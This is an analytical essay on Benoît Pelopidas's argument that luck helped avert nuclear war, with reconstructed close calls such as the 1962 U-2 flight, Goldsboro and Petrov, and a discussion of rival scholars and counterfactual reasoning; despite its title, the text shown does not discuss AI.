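# Benoît Pelopidas on luck and control in the avoidance of nuclear war, and what the argument implies for AI

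## What Pelopidas argues and what he means by luck

Benoît Pelopidas is a French political scientist who studies nuclear weapons and how governments, experts and citizens think about them. He is a full professor at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, where he founded the research programme Nuclear Knowledges. Pelopidas (2025) describes it in his CV as France's first fully independent research programme on nuclear matters, one that refuses money where there is a conflict of interest. Much of his work argues that the world has avoided nuclear war partly by luck, and that the people who make or advise on nuclear policy mostly reason as if luck had played no part. Pelopidas (2017) made this case in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, using the Cuban missile crisis.

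On 14 October 1962 an American spy plane photographed launch sites that the Soviet Union was building in Cuba for nuclear missiles that could reach much of the United States. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade of the island and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles. Khrushchev refused, and for days the two traded public demands and private appeals. In *Nuclear war*, the strategy lecturer Tom Vaughan (2022) places the worst of the crisis on 26 and 27 October, when the Cuban leader Fidel Castro urged Khrushchev to attack the United States and a Soviet crew shot down an American spy plane over Cuba. By 28 October the two leaders had agreed that Khrushchev would withdraw the missiles and that Kennedy would promise not to invade Cuba and would remove American missiles from Turkey. Both sides kept the agreement about Turkey secret.

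### The argument of 2017

Pelopidas begins by arguing that hardly any leaders have managed a nuclear crisis, so what they know comes from other people's interpretations of past ones, above all the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He adds that the last top-level witness of that crisis had died by the time he wrote, so no one is left to contradict the interpreters. They disagree a good deal. Vaughan contrasts Joseph Nye, a political scientist who held that both governments learned from the fright to build arms control and better lines of communication, with John Lewis Gaddis, a historian who thought the crisis showed that nuclear deterrence works.

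If the prevailing interpretation makes the crisis look more controllable than it was, later leaders will be overconfident in the next one. They may push harder, wait longer to back down and see less reason to make the weapons safer. Pelopidas therefore treats overconfidence as a danger in itself, not just a mistake about history.

From the late 1980s, participants in the crisis met with historians, and governments opened their files. This led to the finding that luck contributed to the peaceful outcome. Pelopidas argues that nobody has adequately refuted this finding, but that many scholars and strategists ignore it. He names three sources of the resulting overconfidence. Some interpreters leave luck out. Others admit the limits of control but count as possible only what they can measure (an epistemic inconsistency). Still others admit the limits but conclude that crises can be managed because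 they must be (a practical inconsistency).

The claim that luck prevented a nuclear war has not been refuted, but it has not been proved either. It implies that war would have followed without luck, and nobody can rerun October 1962 to check. Claims that credit Kennedy's judgement or nuclear deterrence can't be checked this way either, but people rarely demand the same proof of them.

Pelopidas claims only that luck was partly responsible for avoiding nuclear war. In CORDIS's *The nuclear gamble*, the European Union's summary of a research project he led, he says that unwanted explosions were avoided "also thanks to luck". Vaughan, who draws on him, goes further and writes that war was avoided by sheer luck and not by rational decisions. Pelopidas's argument does not depend on this stronger claim, which is harder to defend. In *Martin J. Sherwin gives a reinterpretation of the Cuban Missile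 Crisis*, the historian Martin Sherwin (2020) credits luck as well as several decisions that kept the peace, including Kennedy's refusal to follow the Joint Chiefs of Staff and attack Cuba. Both may have been necessary, since luck in the field might not have prevented war if Kennedy had ordered the attack, and his restraint might not have been enough without luck.

The evidence in the 2017 article is narrower than its title suggests. It comes from one crisis and how people have remembered it, mainly in France, where Pelopidas worked from archives that nobody had used for this purpose. He chose France because some of the sources of overconfidence are especially acute there. An extreme case can show that these sources exist, but it is much weaker evidence of how common they are in Washington or Moscow.

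### Where the idea came from

People have attributed the outcome of the Cuban missile crisis to luck since the first memoirs of it appeared. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had advised Kennedy during the crisis, wrote in 1969 that the president owed his success to "plain dumb luck". Acheson was not neutral. He had argued unsuccessfully for air strikes, and luck explained how a policy he thought mistaken could have worked.

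Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defence, is a better witness, because crediting luck took credit away from his own decisions. The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 55* describes a January 1992 meeting where McNamara, Castro and other participants compared what each had known. McNamara learned there that Soviet forces in Cuba had held short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an American invasion. In later years he would hold his thumb and forefinger almost together to show how close nuclear war had been, and say that luck had prevented it.

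The scholarly version draws most on *The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the American political scientist Scott Sagan. Sagan used the history of American nuclear operations to test two theories about dangerous technology. Normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed in the 1980s, holds that some systems will have serious accidents despite every precaution. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways no designer foresaw, and their parts are tightly linked, so problems spread before anyone can intervene. Extra safety devices may make matters worse by adding complexity. High reliability theory holds instead that well-designed organisations can run hazardous systems safely if their leaders put safety first and they build in backups, train people to act well on their own, and learn from mistakes.

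Sagan found that the record of false alarms, accidents and unauthorised actions involving nuclear weapons fitted normal accident theory better than high reliability theory. Nuclear weapons should have been a favourable case for high reliability theory, because no organisation has stronger reasons to be careful than one that handles them. Defenders of the theory can reply that no accidental nuclear detonation or accidental war has ever occurred, and that in each close call the system caught its own error. Sagan's side sees the same close calls as near failures. Both readings are consistent with the absence of a disaster, so choosing between them requires finding out what stopped each accident.

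### Luck as the absence of control

That is the job of the definition that Pelopidas (2020), in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, added three years after the article on Cuba. He defines nuclear luck by its relation to control practices, meaning the devices, procedures and discipline with which people try to determine what happens to the weapons. There is luck when a disaster fails to happen independently of those practices, in spite of them, or because they failed. Some invented cases make the difference plain:

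- Independently of control practices: a lorry carrying a warhead catches fire on a mountain road, the crew cannot put the fire out, and a cloudburst does.
- In spite of control practices: during a crisis an air base follows its alert procedure to the letter and sends up armed bombers. The procedure makes the base look as if it is attacking, but the enemy's radar happens to be out of order that morning.
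- Because control practices failed: headquarters sends a launch order by mistake, and the radio link that should carry it to the crews breaks down.

If an officer disobeys a mistaken order, Pelopidas would count the result as luck even if it came from excellent judgement rather than chance, because military discipline exists to stop officers from disobeying. In a 2022 interview with the podcast Vis a Vis, he called this "fortuitous disobedience" and reported evidence of it from both France and the United States. He said that people who rely on nuclear weapons for security trust someone down the chain of command to recognise and refuse an illegitimate order, while the organisation trains everyone in that chain not to refuse.

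The boundary of the definition is uncertain. In the same interview, Pelopidas worded one form differently, as explosions avoided in spite of the *failure* of a control practice. He called this the only good news among the forms, a kind of resilience in the whole system, but still wanted to count it as luck. But suppose one lock on a bomb fails and a second lock holds. An engineer fitted the second lock for that very case, and a high reliability theorist would call it control. Under the 2020 wording, it does seem to count as control. Anyone who counts lucky escapes has to decide first how to classify such cases, since the total will depend on it.

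### Risk, uncertainty and two things nobody can know

Pelopidas doubts that luck can be quantified. If it could be, allowing for it would be simple. He relies on an old distinction in economics between risk and uncertainty. Risk is danger whose possible outcomes are known and can be given probabilities, as in roulette or car insurance. Under uncertainty, the probabilities, or even the possible outcomes, cannot be known.

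Allison (2022), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, reports that Kennedy quietly told his brother the odds of nuclear war were between one in three and even. Kennedy was the person best placed to make an estimate, but he had no run of similar crises to base it on. The long peace since then is only limited evidence about the risk. If every year carries the same independent chance $p$ of nuclear war, the chance of $n$ years without one is $(1-p)^n$. Over the 77 years from the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 to 2026, this comes to about 93 per cent if $p$ is one in a thousand, and about 46 per cent if $p$ is one in a hundred. The peaceful record is therefore only twice as likely at the lower risk, even though that risk is ten times smaller. The record is strong evidence, though, against an annual chance of one in ten, under which so long a peace would occur about three times in 10,000.

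Even this simple calculation assumes that $p$ is fixed and that each year is independent of the last, and nobody has good grounds for either assumption. The same problem affects Vaughan's remark that nuclear war is inevitable over a long enough period. This follows if the yearly chance stays above some positive minimum, but not if the chance shrinks fast enough.

Many statisticians reject the distinction. Bayesians, who treat probability as a degree of belief, say that people can always state a probability and revise it as evidence comes in, and that those who refuse still act on an implicit one. This seems right about decisions, but it has little bearing on controllability. A leader can hold a coherent belief about the odds of war and still have very little power to change them once a crisis is under way.

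In the 2020 article, Pelopidas names two "unknowables" that define the nuclear world, which are when a nuclear war will happen and whether humanity would survive it. Scientists can model the smoke, cold and failed harvests that would follow a large nuclear exchange, but only such a war could fully test their models, and it might leave nobody alive to learn the result. He accuses scholars of a survivability bias, a habit of thinking as though someone will always survive to draw the lessons. In international relations, "protean power" is the influence that people gain by improvising when events escape control. Pelopidas welcomes work on this idea for its attention to the limits of control, but he finds the same bias there, because people must still be alive to improvise.

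### What he concludes for policy

Pelopidas describes both keeping nuclear weapons and abolishing them as bets. A state that keeps them is betting that control and luck will together prevent nuclear war for as long as the weapons exist. A state that gives them up is betting that the world without them will not be more violent, and that nobody will rebuild them in secret. The luck argument does not by itself show which bet is better, but it does rule out presenting deterrence as the safe choice and disarmament as the gamble. The historian Beatrice Heuser, who credits Pelopidas with the idea for *Fortuna, chance, risk and opportunity in strategy*, traces how generals have gambled since antiquity. She accepts that gambling may make sense where the possible gain is worth the possible loss, but finds it hard to justify in the nuclear age.

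His practical advice is more modest than his argument might suggest. In the Vis a Vis interview he called for incentives for transparency. Organisations whose mandate is near-perfect control have reason to hide when they lost it, and nobody can learn from an accident that stays secret. He also wants to recreate "the possibility of democratic choice" on nuclear weapons policy, an aim quoted in an RJISSF roundtable on his 2022 book *Repenser les choix nucléaires*.

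He is more combative about "nuclear risk reduction", the diplomatic programme of identifying the ways a nuclear war might start and closing them off one at a time. Pelopidas and Egeland (2024), in *The false promise of nuclear risk reduction*, argue that the programme requires knowledge nobody can have, encourages overconfidence in managers, and gives policymakers no real guidance. In their OUPblog summary, *Nuclear risk analysis will not save us*, they note that people have used risk reduction to argue both for deep cuts in stockpiles and for new weapons and a return to nuclear testing. Without a way to measure the risk, the analysis cannot show which of them is right. They do not object to electronic locks on warheads or to crisis hotlines, but they would rather advocates defended such measures on openly moral grounds, or from a general ethic of restraint.

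Pelopidas and Egeland also write that leading figures of the risk reduction school have systematically underestimated the chances of disaster. This creates a difficulty they do not fully resolve, because one cannot underestimate a quantity about which nothing can be known. Lebow and Pelopidas (2023), in *Facing Nuclear War*, likewise conclude from counterfactual reasoning that the risks of unintended escalation were higher than people generally assume. The sensible reading is that one can compare risks without being able to put numbers on them, and so can know that a locked warhead is safer than an unlocked one, or that 1962 was more dangerous than textbooks suggested. But that concedes something to the risk reducers, who could also rely on comparisons instead of numbers.

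His October 2025 CV lists nothing on luck after the 2024 article. His 2025 publications cover related subjects, including conflicts of interest in the funding of nuclear policy research and the way planners treat climate change and nuclear war separately. His article in the January–February 2026 issue of the French foresight journal Futuribles discusses nuclear futures and the case for a renewed "strict sufficiency", a French doctrine under which a state should hold no more nuclear weapons than deterrence requires.

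## Reconstructed incidents: how close the close calls were

### A spy plane over Siberia

We can tell luck from control in a particular case only by finding out what stopped the disaster. The 2017 article's best example took place thousands of miles from Cuba. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report Pelopidas co-wrote for the London think tank Chatham House, reconstructs it almost minute by minute.

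On the night of 26–27 October 1962, Captain Charles Maultsby flew a U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, from Alaska to the North Pole to collect radioactive traces of a Soviet nuclear test. He had to steer by the stars, and the northern lights made that difficult. A rescue plane radioed him to turn left until he could see Orion. Then a voice he could not identify told him to turn 30 degrees right. At 7:59 a.m. Alaskan time, he crossed into Soviet airspace, and the voice told him to turn further right, which would have taken him deeper in. Maultsby challenged the voice with a code and got no answer. When he picked up Russian music on his radio, he realised where he was and headed for Alaska with his fuel running out.

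Soviet MiG fighters chased Maultsby for 300 miles until they had to refuel. The Americans sent two F-102 fighters to find him and escort him home. He ran out of fuel and glided clear of Soviet territory.

The F-102s carried nuclear missiles. The Joint Chiefs had ordered DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels of readiness for war, to take effect worldwide when Kennedy announced the blockade, according to the State Department's *Telegram 6830 from the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Certain Military Commands*. At that level the Alaskan squadron replaced its fighters' conventional missiles with nuclear ones, meant for use against Soviet bomber fleets. In theory only the president could authorise their use, but a pilot alone in his cockpit could fire one by pressing a few buttons. Sagan, whom Lewis and colleagues quote, concluded that the decision was "effectively in the hands of a pilot flying over Alaska".

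Some of this was under control. Washington had chosen the alert, the squadron followed its rules in arming the aircraft, and the pilots did not fire. But nobody had thought to cancel a routine sampling flight near the Soviet Union during a nuclear crisis. McNamara learned only after 9:40 that a U-2 was missing, and another U-2 had permission to fly the same route. Kennedy was "often only dimly aware" of events away from the White House, according to an essay published by the United States Institute of Peace. Nobody in Washington decided to send nuclear weapons towards the Soviet border that morning. It resulted from the combination of an alert order, an arming rule and a rescue mission, each reasonable on its own. Normal accident theory predicts this kind of combination.

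The incident could have led to war in two ways. The F-102s might have met the MiGs, and one of the American pilots might have fired. Some accounts credit the Soviet pilots with the discipline to hold their fire, but if they turned back because they were short of fuel, discipline was at most part of the explanation. Alternatively, Soviet commanders might have taken the U-2 for the start of an attack. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy soon afterwards that such a plane could be "easily taken for a nuclear bomber". He had reason to fear a first strike, since the United States had about 27,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 3,000, according to the historian Barton Bernstein in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*. But Khrushchev was also making a complaint, so he was unlikely to play the danger down. How close his commanders came to mistaking the U-2 for an attack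 is unknown.

### The other evidence from 1962

Like the U-2 flight, a missile test scheduled before the crisis went ahead during it. On 26 October the US Air Force launched a long-range missile from Vandenberg, its base in California. By then other missiles there carried nuclear warheads, so a Soviet observer who knew about them could have misread the launch as an attack. This is weaker evidence than the U-2 flight, because there is no sign that anyone in Moscow was alarmed.

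The Americans' ignorance about Soviet forces in Cuba matters more. Their planners assumed that about 10,000 Soviet troops were on the island, when there were about 40,000, and were unaware of the short-range nuclear weapons there, which McNamara heard about only thirty years later. Lewis and colleagues report that the British chiefs of staff heard on 27 October that the United States was planning to invade in two days. Kennedy held back, but weapons he did not know about can't have been the reason. This is probably the strongest example in the article, since no crisis procedure can allow for a danger that nobody using it has noticed.

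In two other cases, weapons began to arm without an order from anyone. In the early 1960s, NATO crews unloading a Mark 7 nuclear weapon from a plane pulled out its arming wires by mistake, which started the arming sequence. In 1961 and 1962, lightning struck Jupiter missiles in Italy several times, and some of the strikes partly armed the warheads. Neither case is much evidence of how Kennedy and Khrushchev handled the crisis.

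The article's treatment of the DEFCON 2 alert as a further loss of control needs correcting. On 24 October General Thomas Power raised Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers and long-range missiles, to DEFCON 2, one step short of war. Sherwin (2020), in *Gambling with armageddon*, calls it the only time that American forces have reached that level. According to Defense Media Network's *Cuban Missile Crisis 50th Anniversary*, the commanders declared the alert unilaterally, "as was their right under standing orders", and Kennedy was furious. In Sagan's account, Washington authorised the alert, but Power announced it to his forces on his own initiative, in an uncoded message that the Soviets could overhear. Sagan's version is more trustworthy because he worked from the military records. On his account, Power's breach was smaller than an unauthorised alert would have been,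 but he still sent Moscow a threat that the president had not chosen to send.

Britain had a similar ambiguity. The government had deliberately allowed the head of its bomber force, Sir Kenneth Cross, to order a certain level of alert without asking ministers. Crews later recalled going beyond that level on 27 October, when they sat in their aircraft at five minutes' readiness for some hours, and it is still unclear why.

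### Petrov and Goldsboro

Two cases from outside the 2017 article have become the standard examples in this debate. Pelopidas discusses the first, the case of the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, in his 2020 article. On the night of 25 September 1983, Petrov was covering a supervisor's shift at the control centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites when the system reported five incoming American missiles. Protocol required him to report the warning to his superiors immediately, because the leadership would have only eight to ten minutes to retaliate. Petrov thought five missiles were far too few for a first strike, and the system could not detect the missiles' trails. He reported a false alarm, then waited 15 to 20 minutes to find out whether he was right. He later suggested that the satellite had mistaken reflected sunlight for launches.

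The second case is a peacetime accident in January 1961, when a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. In *The final switch*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) traces what happened to the bomb that came closer to exploding. He draws on an internal film and a declassified review from Sandia, the American laboratory responsible for making sure bombs go off only when they should.

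1. Each bomb had a safety pin on a cord, so that the crew could pull it from the cockpit. The bomb bay twisted as the plane came apart and pulled the pin out of one bomb.
2. When that bomb fell free, its generator started and supplied power.
3. Pressure switches, a parachute, a timer and batteries then worked in sequence, as they would have done over a target.
4. On landing, a crush switch sent the signal to fire.

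One switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe", and it prevented an explosion of about four megatons. The Sandia engineers in the film say that some people could conclude the bomb "worked exactly like designed", while others could point out that every switch but one had operated. They add that this type of switch had operated inadvertently in some thirty other incidents.

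The second bomb is less famous, but we can learn more about the switch from it. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) includes Sandia's report from the month after the crash. The second bomb's parachute did not open, so one of the batteries it needed never came on. It had the same kind of switch that kept the first bomb from exploding, also set to "safe", but the impact turned the indicator to "armed". The impact also wrecked the contacts inside the switch, so this bomb was never close to exploding.

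### The case against luck

Lewis and colleagues left Goldsboro out of the Chatham House report because they excluded weapons accidents. They selected thirteen cases between 1962 and 2002 in which someone contemplated using nuclear weapons and nearly did so through misjudgement or misperception. They also left out the Berlin crisis of 1961 because they attributed it to deliberate hedging rather than misperception. They warn that the list is incomplete, that other interpretations are possible, and that Britain and the United States feature heavily partly because they release more documents.

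The way they selected cases causes a problem they don't discuss. They report that individual judgement, often against protocol, "saved the day" on several occasions, but they were likely to find this because they picked cases for the part that human judgement played in them. The list shows that such rescues happened, but it can't show how rescue by judgement compares with rescue by machinery, or how often crises stayed under control.

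In *“On the Brink”—Really?*, the French strategist Bruno Tertrais (2017) examined a wider set of cases, comprising 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. He concluded that the people in charge of the weapons had, with rare exceptions, been responsible, prudent and careful. He rated the incidents from not so close to very distant, and rejected the view that luck explains why they ended well. His paper came out in April 2017, nearly two months before Pelopidas's article, so it presents an opposing case but is not a reply.

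Several of the Chatham House cases fit his reading. During the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, according to a former Israeli government aide, the defence minister asked the prime minister to authorise preparations for a nuclear demonstration, and she refused. That is civilian control working. In November 1979 someone fed test data about a Soviet attack into an American warning system, and a separate set of radars showed that no missiles were coming. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced reports of 220 incoming missiles and then 2,200. The president's national security adviser was a minute away from telling him when a third call came to say that no other warning system had detected anything. Both times the backups did their job, as high reliability theory would expect. (Its critics would point out that the Americans tightened their rules after the first false alarm, and had the second within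 a year.)

Official figures also support the sceptics. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents 1950-1980* lists 32 accidents, some of which put the weapons under very severe stress, and none caused even a partial nuclear detonation. But only accidents involving the later, fully assembled bombs tested the switches. In early designs, crews kept the nuclear material apart from the explosives until they needed the bomb, so some of the early weapons could not have produced a nuclear explosion whatever the crash did to them.

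Tertrais's best argument is the regularity of the record. If nearly everyone in 49 cases behaved prudently, then these organisations seem to produce prudence reliably, perhaps by selecting and training the right people. But an officer can be called prudent whether he followed the rules or broke them. In November 1962 the head of the British intelligence station in Moscow received the agreed signal that a Soviet attack was imminent. He was supposed to tell London and Washington, but he guessed, correctly, that the Soviets had caught the agent who held the code, and he told neither. Tertrais can call that responsible behaviour. Pelopidas can call it luck, because the warning procedure had failed and one man stopped the false alarm by not passing it on. They can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether another officer in his place would have done the same.

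The historian Campbell Craig agrees with Sagan that common sense, restraint by Soviet pilots and "simple dumb luck" did more to prevent war in 1962 than safety systems did. He also thinks deterrence worked, in that Kennedy and Khrushchev were both too frightened of nuclear war to choose it. He therefore thinks such a war is more likely to begin by accident than by choice. Sagan wanted safer command systems and fewer new nuclear states. Craig objects that these aims conflict, because a government that spends billions making its arsenal safer also signals to other countries that it means to keep it.

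### Would another officer, or another switch, have done as well?

Petrov's judgement was a skill, and the last switch at Goldsboro was there by design. The usual reply is that someone else might have been on duty and the switch might have been faulty. That is a fair test of control. If the outcome would have been the same with a different officer or a different bomb, it can be credited to the system.

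Petrov's case is only moderate evidence of luck. He was filling in for someone else, and a more obedient man would have followed orders and passed the warning on. But Petrov was not the only person who could have prevented a war. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that a superior might have judged the alarm false too. They also cite Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel, on how unreliable the warning system was and how often it raised alarms. Officers used to false alarms would have had good reason to doubt this one. War was therefore less likely than the popular story suggests, but Soviet control practices deserve little credit for that, since the doubt came from the system's poor record.

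A better case for luck is the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo near Cuba in October 1962. The Americans had told Moscow that they would drop practice depth charges to make submarines surface, but nobody told the crews. When the charges hit B-59, its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war might have begun and wanted to fire the torpedo. Another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded him to wait for instructions. Firing B-59's torpedo required three officers to agree. This rule was a control practice, and it may have mattered a good deal, but the other three submarines in the squadron required only two officers. The evidence is also thinner than the story's fame suggests. The account of Savitsky's outburst comes from the recollections of a fellow officer, published forty years later, who gave some of the credit to the political officer as well.

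In *The Missiles of 1962*, a retelling of the crisis, the political scientist Katzenstein (2025) likewise treats base commanders and submarine captains as crucial in stopping escalation. On this account, the credit extends well beyond Kennedy and Khrushchev, and the outcome depended on many people whom neither leader had chosen or could reach.

The safe setting at Goldsboro prevented an explosion, as it was meant to, so Pelopidas's 2020 definition counts the outcome as control, however alarming the margin. McNamara credited chance instead, telling officials in 1963 that a nuclear explosion had been avoided "by the slightest margin of chance". The thirty-odd faulty switches partly support him, but nobody reports how many times such switches stayed where they should, so we can't tell whether they failed thirty times in a hundred uses or thirty times in a hundred thousand.

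The second bomb supports McNamara better, because it shows why counting safety devices can mislead. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs had called the risk of an accidental detonation negligible, citing four separate control mechanisms. Suppose each of four devices fails in one crash out of a hundred. If they fail independently, all four fail together in one crash out of a hundred million, since $0.01^4 = 10^{-8}$. But a plane breaking up in the air subjects all four to the same accident. If the break-up reliably defeats three of them, the chance that all four fail is one in a hundred. At Goldsboro, the crash also disturbed the fourth device on one of the two bombs.

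### What a reconstruction cannot measure

The same arithmetic limits what anyone can conclude from a close call. For Maultsby's flight to cause a nuclear war, the F-102s had to meet the MiGs, an American pilot had to fire a nuclear missile, and Moscow had to respond with nuclear weapons. Historians can show that each step was physically possible and that nothing reliable would have prevented some of them. The documents are consistent with each step having an even chance once the one before it had happened, which would put the chance of war at one in eight. They are also consistent with a one in twenty chance for each step, which would put it at one in 8,000.

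Reconstruction is still very valuable. Before historians did this work, an official could believe that no American pilot would be able to fire a nuclear missile on his own. Sagan's account of the F-102s makes that belief untenable without estimating any probability. Scouras, writing on how to assess the likelihood of nuclear war, calls knowledge of close calls an essential foundation but warns that no single method is enough.

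We can't judge how great the danger was by counting known incidents. The list is surely incomplete, particularly for China and North Korea, about which Lewis and colleagues found little public information. It may also include events that were never very dangerous. A longer list could reflect more danger, or just more openness and better archives.

Weapons engineers had the same difficulty. According to a later Sandia history obtained by the National Security Archive, reviewers conducting a formal review of the American stockpile in the mid-1970s could not predict the chance of a nuclear detonation in certain kinds of accident, or even show analytically how unsafe a given weapon was. One possible conclusion was that the whole stockpile needed replacing. Because no accidental detonation had ever occurred, senior officials decided it was acceptable to do more studies and improve the weapons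 gradually.

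## Texts, archives, surveys and experiments: how a survived crisis comes to look controlled

Pelopidas thinks interpreters of the Cuban missile crisis, like those officials, have treated a good outcome as a reason for confidence. In his 2017 article, he traces this mistake to three sources: epistemic and practical inconsistency, a refusal to study rigorously how events could have gone otherwise (counterfactual reasoning), and a memory of the crisis that leaves out the fear. People who reject counterfactuals or inherit such a memory can leave luck out of their accounts without deciding to.

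### Admitting the limits of control, then setting them aside

Pelopidas uses John Lewis Gaddis as his example of epistemic inconsistency. As Pelopidas reads him, Gaddis accepts that the leaders of 1962 did not control everything but treats as possible only what he can measure. Gaddis's 1986 essay on the "long peace" credited nuclear weapons, among other causes, with keeping the superpowers from war. Pelopidas returned to the essay in a discussion of his own 2022 book, held by the historians' network H-Diplo and published as *Roundtable Review 15-17* (Maguire, Evangelista and colleagues, 2023). He complained there that writers since Gaddis have made such claims without assessing luck, as though the assessment were unnecessary, impossible or both.

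He had described how this happens in *Schelling, la dissuasion et la chance* (Pelopidas, Frozel Barros and Motta, 2019), an interview in the journal Émulations. Scholars quote McNamara and Acheson on luck, or General Lee Butler, who commanded American nuclear forces at the end of the Cold War and credited divine providence. Then they recast the luck as skilful management of risk, because they don't know what else to do with it. A historian could object that a factor nobody can measure can't count for much in an explanation. That objection justifies leaving the cause of the peace partly open, but not crediting deterrence with luck's share, as a writer does by dropping luck and keeping everything else.

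*Essence of Decision*, Graham Allison's study of the crisis, which he revised with Philip Zelikow in 1999, explains government actions in three ways: as the choices of a rational leader, as the output of organisations following their routines, and as the result of bargaining among officials. Katzenstein points out that the organisational and bargaining models give no assurance that anyone controls events. Pelopidas objects that Allison and Zelikow present these models and still conclude that crises can be managed because they must be. In the interview he blames their discipline more than the two men. Security scholars expect a study of a nuclear crisis to end with advice on handling the next one, but a writer who takes luck seriously has to accept that the next one may be unmanageable.

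It is a mistake to infer that something can be done from the fact that it must be done. A fire chief must plan for a blaze that may be beyond any brigade's ability to control, and the planning is sensible as long as nobody takes it as proof that the brigade will cope. A scholar who admits the role of luck can still make recommendations. Katzenstein recalls that one of the main pieces of advice the leaders of 1962 left to their successors was to stay out of any major crisis that might spiral out of control.

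### The quarrel over Schelling

Pelopidas brings a related charge against Thomas Schelling, the economist whose *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) gave nuclear deterrence much of its vocabulary. Schelling was working on the problem of making threats credible, which Pelopidas explained to his interviewers with a joke. They would believe him if he threatened to walk out when the interview went badly, but not if he threatened to kill them both with a bazooka. A threat to answer a limited attack with nuclear war is hard to believe for the same reason. Schelling's solution was "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government only has to convince its opponent that a crisis might get out of hand and lead to nuclear war, not that it would choose one.

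Pelopidas objects that "chance" in Schelling's theory is much narrower than uncertainty. Schelling worked with a limited set of outcomes, assigned probabilities to some of them and set aside accidental escalation. He wrote in 1960 that decisions, not accidents, cause war. In Pelopidas's view, Schelling confused risk with uncertainty and reintroduced the assumption of controllability after seeming to abandon it. Deterrence theorists could then suppose that their theory had already dealt with loss of control. Pelopidas adds that this was at least how people received the work.

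By Pelopidas's account, Katzenstein took up this criticism in a 2018 book. Katzenstein now holds that Schelling was "fully cognizant" of uncertainty and that many of his readers mistook him. He quotes Schelling's statement that the uncertainty in such a threat has to come from outside the threatener's control, which is good evidence that Schelling understood the point. But Katzenstein also counts the words in *The Strategy of Conflict* and finds "risk" 102 times, "chance" 75 times (mostly meaning risk), "uncertainty" ten times and "luck" once. He reports that Schelling was exuberant when the missile crisis broke, because he expected Khrushchev to be humiliated, and could not understand the anxiety around Kennedy. Soon afterwards Stanley Kubrick, who was planning the film that became *Dr. Strangelove*, asked Schelling how a nuclear war might start, and Schelling told him he could think of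 no plausible way.

So the two scholars disagree less than they seem to. Both think readers took a theory of manageable risk from Schelling, but they differ over how much he was responsible for that reading. Katzenstein's evidence suggests that he was responsible for a good deal of it. Schelling knew that events could escape control, but in October 1962 that possibility did not worry him much.

Reading the Cuban missile crisis as successful coercion may have encouraged escalation in Vietnam. Pelopidas cites the historian Bruce Kuklick, who argues that ideas like Schelling's became the intellectual basis for that escalation. President Lyndon Johnson saw Cuba as a victory won through American military superiority and the ability to hurt the other side. This matches the 2017 article's warning that leaders may push harder because they misread the last crisis. But Vietnam was a conventional war,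 and Johnson had many other reasons for fighting it.

### Refusing to ask what else could have happened

Vincent Touze, who wrote a French study of the missile crisis, dismisses scenarios in which an accident leads to war. Pelopidas treats this as an example of refusing to reason counterfactually. But Touze's claim that an accident would not have led to war is itself counterfactual, because it concerns how Kennedy and Khrushchev would have reacted to something that never happened. Touze may be right, since both men badly wanted a way out by 27 October. Still, both he and Pelopidas need evidence about what the two leaders would have done.

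In the 2019 interview, Pelopidas says that French diplomatic history treats counterfactual thinking as anathema. In his reply to Maguire and colleagues, he extends the complaint to most diplomatic historians, who he says have an "allergy" to it. He thinks they often go from disliking the method to asserting that luck played no part, or that nobody could assess its part. He makes exceptions for Sherwin and Serhii Plokhy, whose histories of the crisis appeared in 2020 and 2021. Both are substantial books by well-known historians, so the neglect is less complete than when he wrote the 2017 article.

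The historian Francis Gavin and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow debated the use of counterfactuals in the journal Security Studies in 2015. Gavin argued for caution. Historians have good reason to be cautious, because changing one event may change everything after it, and no archive holds records of what did not happen. Lebow argued that counterfactuals are unavoidable, since even the claim that deterrence kept the peace contains one. He is right, but that doesn't make every counterfactual worth arguing about. He and other defenders of the method ask writers to make small changes to the record and spell out each later step.

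Pelopidas applies a rule like this in the roundtable, against an argument he dislikes. Many people say that Russia would not have invaded Ukraine if Ukraine had kept the Soviet nuclear weapons it inherited in 1991. He answers that keeping a working arsenal was close to impossible because Ukraine did not have the launch codes, could not make nuclear fuel or warheads, and had no supply of tritium, a gas that decays and needs regular replacement. One has to change a great many facts to imagine a nuclear-armed Ukraine, but very few to imagine that Maultsby's escorts met the Soviet fighters over Siberia.

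Counterfactuals can also mislead people who use them carefully. In 2001 Lebow and the psychologist Philip Tetlock published experiments in which specialists judged how likely the missile crisis had been to end as it did. Specialists who worked through specific ways it could have ended worse came to rate those endings as more likely. This fits Pelopidas's argument, since people who never do the exercise will overestimate how likely the peaceful ending was. But the exercise also pushed some specialists' estimates too high, so that their probabilities added up to more than 100 per cent. Reading a long list of close calls could inflate estimates in the same way.

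### France in October 1962

If fear teaches people how little control leaders have, people who never felt it should be the most overconfident. Pelopidas therefore studied France under President Charles de Gaulle. He used presidential correspondence, a newsreel of 31 October 1962, the school curriculum and the writings of three strategists: the sociologist Raymond Aron and the generals Pierre Gallois and André Beaufre. He reports that fear of nuclear war is largely absent from this material. The strategists disagreed about doctrine; Gallois, for example, believed that a small nuclear force could deter a great power, and Aron doubted it. They matter because they shaped how France thought about the nuclear force it was then building.

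The archival evidence is weaker than the argument requires. The sample of documents was incomplete, so Pelopidas may have missed letters that expressed fear. Algeria had become independent in July after nearly eight years of war, and on 28 October, the day the crisis ended, the French voted in a referendum on electing their president directly. People who wrote to the president about Algeria may have been preoccupied rather than calm about the crisis. The newsreel came out three days after the settlement, when even people who had been frightened would have been relieved.

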